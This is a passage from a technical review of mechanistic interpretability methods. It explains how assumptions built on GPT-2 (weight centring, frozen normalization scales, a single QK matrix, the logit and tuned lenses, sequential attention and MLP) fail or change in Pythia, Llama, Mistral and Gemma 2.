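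That similarity doesn't mean the four models have similar circuits, because a multiple-choice question about the capital of France doesn't test how a model copies names. The models also differed in how much text they were trained on. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens, but a larger vocabulary fits more text into each token, so the GPT-2 version was trained on 264 GB of text and the Gemma 2 version on 471 GB. Altıntaş and colleagues also trained four models on equal amounts of text and found the same pattern of robustness. They point out that existing tokenizers differ in several ways at once. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 54 tokenizers that vary in four aspects of design, again with the architecture and training text fixed. Tokenizer choice affected how well the models predicted text in every language, and the effect was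 largest in languages with little training data.

The 14 released models would suit a circuit experiment. One could measure induction scores and trace the IOI circuit in the four versions, first with names that are a single token in all of them, then with names that some of them split. The greater-than task would need a separate prompt for each version, scored over complete years as above. If the heads' roles matched across versions on single-token names but differed on split ones, the tokenizer would explain the difference, since nothing else in the design varies.

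The experiment would also need several training runs for each tokenizer. Different runs of the same design put the same role in different heads, so unless that variation is measured, any difference between two versions could be due to chance. Only 40% of the training tokens were English, and models of this size may not do IOI reliably, so a first step would be to check that all four versions can do the task.

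## Assumptions built into the analysis methods

Most methods for analysing models such as Llama and Pythia date from work on GPT-2 and toy transformers, and they rely on five simplifications. Three are exact in GPT-2 small but fail in later models because of one design change. The other two, freezing the normalization scale and reading intermediate states through the output matrix, were approximations even in GPT-2.

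| Simplification | GPT-2 small | Pythia | Llama and Mistral | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean from the weights leaves the output unchanged | Exact | Exact | False | False |
| Freezing the normalization scale gives a head's direct effect | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate, with more scales to freeze |
| One QK matrix describes where a head attends | Exact | False for the rotated quarter of dimensions | False | False |
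| The output matrix can read intermediate states | Rough | Rough | Rough | Rough |
| Attention runs before the MLP in each layer | Exact | False | Exact | Exact |

### Centring the weights

Every layer of GPT-2 reads the residual stream through LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(x) = w ⊙ (x − x̄ · 1) / σ + b

Here x̄ is the mean of the coordinates of x, σ is their standard deviation, 1 is the vector of ones, and w and b are learned. Because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, nothing that a component writes along the vector of ones can affect a later layer. Researchers can therefore remove that part from the weights in advance. For a matrix W that writes to a stream with d dimensions, the centred version is

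W′ = (I − (1/d) · 1 · 1ᵀ) W

Centring replaces W with W′, whose columns each sum to zero. This makes weights easier to compare by removing a part of W that has no effect on GPT-2's output.

RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without subtracting their mean, so its output depends on the mean. The table shows a small vector before and after centring, without the learned weights.

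| Vector | After LayerNorm | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1, −1) | (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) | (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, −0.58) |
| (2, 0, 0, −2), the same vector centred | (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) | (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) |

Centring the weights of Llama, Mistral or Gemma therefore changes what later layers receive. The change may be small at most tokens, since centring removes only one of 4,096 directions in Llama 2 7B. It is larger at tokens with massive activations. A single value of 2,622 raises the mean by 0.64, so centring would shift each ordinary coordinate at that token by more than its typical size.

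The table's bottom row also shows that the two normalizations agree when the mean is zero. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) proved in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* that centring the columns of a linear layer lets RMSNorm replace the LayerNorm after it, with identical outputs and an equivalent training process. For a residual stream, every branch that writes to it needs centring. The replacement fails if a nonlinear function such as ReLU feeds the LayerNorm directly. They used the conversion to make models 2% to 12% faster, but the proof also helps compare designs. GPT-2 small is equivalent to an RMSNorm model that uses only 767 of its 768 dimensions. Llama has no such unused dimension, so the conversion doesn't work in the other direction.

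According to the TransformerLens documentation for *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, researchers can still fold RMSNorm's learned scaling into the neighbouring matrices but should switch off centring and the folding of biases. The library's general processing function centres weights by default, so anyone who calls it on Llama should check the setting.

Centring the unembedding matrix relies on softmax rather than LayerNorm. It subtracts the average over the vocabulary, which shifts every logit by the same amount and does not affect the softmax output. This works in Llama and Mistral too. Gemma 2 is an exception because its released configuration passes each final logit z through the function 30 · tanh(z / 30). Logits of 25 and 22 come out 1.7 apart, while logits of 5 and 2 come out 2.96 apart, so subtracting 20 from both would make the model more confident.

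### Adding up contributions to the logits

The final residual stream is the sum of the outputs o_c of all components. After folding in the learned weights, the logit of token t is, apart from a constant,

logit(t) = Σ_c u(t) · o_c / S

where u(t) is the unembedding vector and S is the final normalization scale. Direct logit attribution treats each term as one component's contribution. For a name mover, it gives (u(Mary) − u(John)) · o_c / S.

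These terms add up exactly on any one prompt if the normalization scale S keeps its recorded value. Removing a head also changes S, which accounts for part of self-repair. Elhage and colleagues described the scale as a variable reweighting of the paths that pass through a normalization step, and warned that this makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni et al., 2025) used fine-tuning to remove every LayerNorm from all the GPT-2 sizes with little increase in loss (0.03 in GPT-2 XL). In the resulting models, direct logit attribution gives a component's direct effect exactly, because there is no LayerNorm scale left to change. GPT-2's entropy neurons stop working in these models, as one would expect of neurons that act through the final scale.

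Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. A forum post on the same work, also titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the two methods on IOI prompts in GPT-2 small with and without LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm did not make the estimates more accurate, and the post concludes that softmax and the MLPs must be the main source of error. The frozen scale is therefore a minor problem for methods of this kind. All of this evidence comes from GPT-2, but the amount of fine-tuning data needed to remove LayerNorm grew more slowly than model size, so removing it from larger models might also be possible.

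Gemma 2 adds a second scale. It normalizes the combined output of the heads in a layer before adding it to the stream:

x_new = x + γ ⊙ (Σ_h o_h) / s

Here o_h is the output of head h, s is the root mean square of the summed outputs and γ is a learned vector. A head's contribution to the logit of t becomes

u(t) · (γ ⊙ o_h) / (s · S)

Gemma 2 normalizes the output of each attention layer before adding it to the residual stream. Researchers can still add up the contributions of individual heads to the logits if they treat the scale of this normalization as a constant, along with the scale of the final normalization. The same applies to the neurons of an MLP layer, because Gemma 2 normalizes the MLP's output too.

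Ablation is harder to interpret because removing a head changes s, which rescales every other head in the layer. Suppose two heads write 3 units and 1 unit in the direction that favours "Mary", the other heads write nothing, and the normalization fixes the total length at 4. Without the stronger head, the weaker head's output grows from 1 unit to 4, so the logit doesn't change. In GPT-2, the same ablation would remove 3 units. This example is extreme because the other heads write nothing. If they together wrote a vector of length 10 in a perpendicular direction, removing the stronger head would increase the weaker head's output by only 7%.

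Removing a head's output o_h from the residual stream changes the scale s that the normalization divides by. This rescaling could look like self-repair even if no other head changed what it computes. To measure the head's own effect, researchers can keep s at its original value and subtract γ ⊙ o_h / s from the normalized stream, where γ is the normalization's learned gain. Removing o_h before the normalization and recomputing s measures what the model would do without the head. The difference between the two results is due to rescaling.

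### One matrix for where a head attends

GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, so a head can use a single QK matrix for every pair of positions. The queries and keys also have learned biases, but these are easy to absorb into the weights by treating the stream as having an extra dimension that always equals one, as Elhage and colleagues did.

With RoPE, the score between positions i and j is

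score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Q R(i − j) W_Kᵀ xⱼ

where R(i − j) is the rotation for the distance between them. The head has a different QK matrix for every distance, and the product W_Q W_Kᵀ describes only distance zero. Suppose that a token's query and key line up perfectly in a pair that rotates by one radian per token. The pair contributes 1 to the score at distance zero and −0.99 at distance three. Someone who read the unrotated matrix would conclude that the head matches identical tokens, when at distance three it avoids them. For a pair that rotates by 0.001 radians per token, the contribution is still 0.995 after 100 tokens, so the unrotated matrix is a fair guide to heads that use only slow pairs.

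One solution is to analyse a separate matrix for each distance. The first version of ACC, the tracing method that Franco and colleagues later improved, did this. It made the code more complicated and gave each distance its own set of singular directions. ACC++ needs only one matrix per head, because it applies the rotation to the token vectors before they reach the matrix. The method uses the pseudoinverse of the query weights, written W_Q⁺, which undoes W_Q in the sense that W_Q⁺ W_Q is the identity. Define

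Mᵢ = W_Q R(i) W_Q⁺

Then the query of the modified vector is the rotated query of the original one:

xᵢᵀ Mᵢ W_Q = xᵢᵀ W_Q R(i) (W_Q⁺ W_Q) = xᵢᵀ W_Q R(i)

In other words, ACC++ computes the query, rotates it and then finds a residual-stream vector that would have produced the rotated query directly. It does the same for the keys with a matrix Nⱼ, which gives

score(i, j) = (xᵢᵀ Mᵢ) · W_Q W_Kᵀ · (Nⱼ xⱼ)

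ACC++ handles biases the same way. It finds the vector whose query equals the bias, b_Qᵀ W_Q⁺, and adds it to the token vector. Only the biases matter for GPT-2, only the rotations for Gemma 2, and both for Pythia, where ACC++ adds the bias before applying the rotation.

The derivation requires W_Q and W_K to have full column rank, meaning that no query or key dimension is redundant. For the pseudoinverse to be accurate in practice, neither matrix can be close to losing full rank. Franco and colleagues tested this with the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value. It was below 1,000 in every head of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and usually much lower. Applying the method to Llama or Mistral would require repeating the check.

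The repair gives the exact total score, but the token vectors now depend on position. A singular direction uₖ corresponds to the direction Mᵢ uₖ in the original stream, which changes with i. If a whole sentence moves ten tokens later, the distances between its tokens stay the same, and so does every score within it, but each score can divide differently among the singular directions.

Token positions could affect how similar two circuits look, because ACC++ identifies a signal partly by its singular direction. Pythia's IOI circuits grouped by sentence pattern, while GPT-2's did not. Since sentence patterns differ in where the names fall, some of Pythia's apparent sensitivity to wording may come from token positions. Tracing the same sentence after different amounts of filler text would show how much.

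### Reading intermediate states through the output matrix

The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix W_U to the residual stream after layer ℓ:

lens(x_ℓ) = Norm(x_ℓ) W_U

The logit lens applies a model's output layer to an intermediate layer, which shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The online author nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 with GPT-2, where the predictions move fairly steadily towards the final answer. The method assumes that intermediate layers represent a likely next token in the same way as the last layer, which a transformer's design doesn't guarantee.

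*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) collects cases where the assumption fails. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an EleutherAI model, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 on the paper's example text. In BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and Meta's OPT 125M, the top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. OPT's tied embeddings may contribute to this, although GPT-2 also has them and seems to avoid the problem after its first MLP layer.

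The logit lens's predictions are biased even where they look sensible. Belrose and colleagues compared the lens's average prediction over many positions with the model's average final prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. A token that seems to lose probability in later layers may therefore be one that the lens always overrates in early layers.

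The logit lens may fail for two reasons. It skips the remaining layers, whose average output may be far from zero, so it leaves out a constant that the final layer expects. Features may also drift, so that the same information lies along different directions in different layers. If layer 6 represents "Mary" along one direction and the last layer uses a perpendicular one, the logit lens won't show "Mary" at layer 6.

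Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix A_ℓ and a learned vector b_ℓ for each layer:

tuned lens(x_ℓ) = Norm(A_ℓ x_ℓ + b_ℓ) W_U

The tuned lens applies a learned matrix and vector to each layer's output before the unembedding. The matrix translates from the layer's directions to the final layer's, and the vector supplies the constant missing from the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained both to match the model's final predictions, without changing the model or its unembedding matrix. In Pythia models of all sizes, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and in GPT-Neo-2.7B it was much less biased. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, and a lens trained on LLaMA worked nearly as well on Vicuna as one trained on Vicuna directly.

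A trained lens could use information that the model ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the tuned lens and removed them from the model's states. Removing them also tended to strongly affect the model's output, which suggests that the lens and the model mostly use the same information.

### What the tuned lens leaves unsolved

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it can hide the steps in between. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, criticizes both the tuned lens and the logit lens for revealing what a model is likely to predict more than what it is computing. It also cites evidence that the tuned lens skips more intermediate computation than the logit lens. In GPT-2 small's circuit for continuing a sequence, for example, a successor head may supply "ninth" before an MLP produces "September".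 A lens that shows "September" too early would hide the step the researcher wants to find.

Early layers are difficult for both the logit lens and the tuned lens. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), most of the logit lens's top predictions there are uncommon words, probably just because most of the vocabulary consists of uncommon words. The tuned lens's top predictions are instead very common tokens. A lens trained to match the final output might learn to predict common words when a layer contains little information about that output, so the paper tested the tuned lens's faithfulness in these layers and concluded that the common words reflect information in the layers themselves.

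In Gemma 2 2B, which lens works better depends on the purpose. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used the logit lens and the tuned lens to choose a layer for steering, which means adding a direction to the residual stream to change the output. Using the logit lens led to the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five types of task, while using the tuned lens did so only for geography. For analogies, steering worked best at layer 24 and was only 8% as effective at layer 21, the layer selected with the tuned lens. According to the paper, this is because the model applies its own normalization and unembedding matrix to an added direction, without the tuned lens's correction.

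The tuned lens made Gemma's middle layers more readable, raising the score for geography at layer 22 from 0.260 to 0.698. It didn't fix an anomaly at the final layer, although it did in a Qwen model, where the score rose from 0.002 to 0.576. The paper infers that Gemma's final layer represents information differently. A simpler possible explanation to rule out first is that the code applied the final normalization wrongly, because the logit lens should reproduce the model's own output exactly after the last layer.

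### Skipping and swapping layers

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) tested directly whether layers share a representation. It skipped single layers of Llama 2 7B or swapped neighbouring ones, with no further training, and measured how well the model predicted the last word of a passage. Skipping an early layer severely damaged its predictions, while most changes to the middle layers had much less effect. The last few layers were also sensitive. Cosine similarities between the states of different layers gave the same division into a beginning, a large middle and an end, though the outliers in Llama 2 make this measure unreliable on its own.

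The middle layers share a representation but perform different functions. Llama 2 7B did worse when Sun, Pickett and colleagues replaced its middle layers with copies of the centre layer than when they skipped those layers.

Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in the order of the layers. The paper does not explain why, and it describes Pythia as having the same architecture as OPT, overlooking Pythia's rotary positions and parallel blocks. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, only the last layer formed the end group.

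None of these experiments used the logit lens, but they suggest where it should work. A middle layer can read the state of another middle layer, so comparing such states is reasonable. But the unembedding matrix only receives the output of the last layer, whose representation differs from that of the middle layers. Belrose and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia-12B. A translator trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with little loss, but it worked less well the more the two layers' statistics differed.

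### Attention and MLPs in parallel

In GPT-2, the MLP reads what attention has just written, and Elhage and colleagues used this to work out what a neuron in a one-layer model responds to. Ignoring normalization, the input to the neurons at position i is

W_in · e(tᵢ) + Σ_h Σⱼ A_h(i, j) · W_in · OV_h · e(tⱼ)

Here e(t) is the embedding of token t and W_in holds the neurons' input weights. The first term is the effect of the current token, and the rest is the effect of the tokens that the heads attend to. In a parallel block like Pythia's, only the first term remains.

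In each GPT-2 layer, attention runs before the MLP, so a first-layer neuron can respond to "York" only when "New" comes before it, if a head in that layer attends to "New". Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so its first-layer neurons respond to "York" the same way whatever comes before it. Pythia's neurons can't recognize the phrase until the second layer, so a step that GPT-2 completes within one layer may take two in Pythia. Anyone who looks for a GPT-2 mechanism at the same layer of Pythia-160M could therefore miss it.

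Pythia also has fewer possible paths than GPT-2. If each layer's attention is treated as one component, information in GPT-2 can bypass a layer, go through attention, go through the MLP, or go through attention and then the MLP. Pythia lacks the last option. Over twelve layers, GPT-2 small has 4¹² paths (about 16.8 million) and Pythia-160M has 3¹² (about 531,000). Most of these paths probably carry very little, so the difference in what the models can compute is smaller than the ratio suggests.

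Circuit-tracing code has to match the connections in each model. GPT-2 small has 144 connections from a head to the MLP in the same layer, and Pythia-160M has none. Code that includes these connections when tracing Pythia can give a score to a route that doesn't exist. Patching the residual stream between attention and the MLP is also impossible in Pythia, which has no such intermediate state. The nearest equivalent is to patch the attention output, which affects only later layers.

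Losing these paths may matter more for some tasks than others. Sun, Pickett and colleagues ran many middle layers of Llama 2 7B in parallel on the same input and averaged their outputs. This is a much harsher change than Pythia's design, and Llama was not trained for it, yet performance declined gradually on every benchmark except grade-school maths problems. In one example, the altered model set up the right calculations but got the arithmetic wrong. Greater-than and sequence continuation are closer to arithmetic than IOI is, and in GPT-2 small they also depend heavily on MLPs, so their circuits are the most likely to change in models with parallel blocks.
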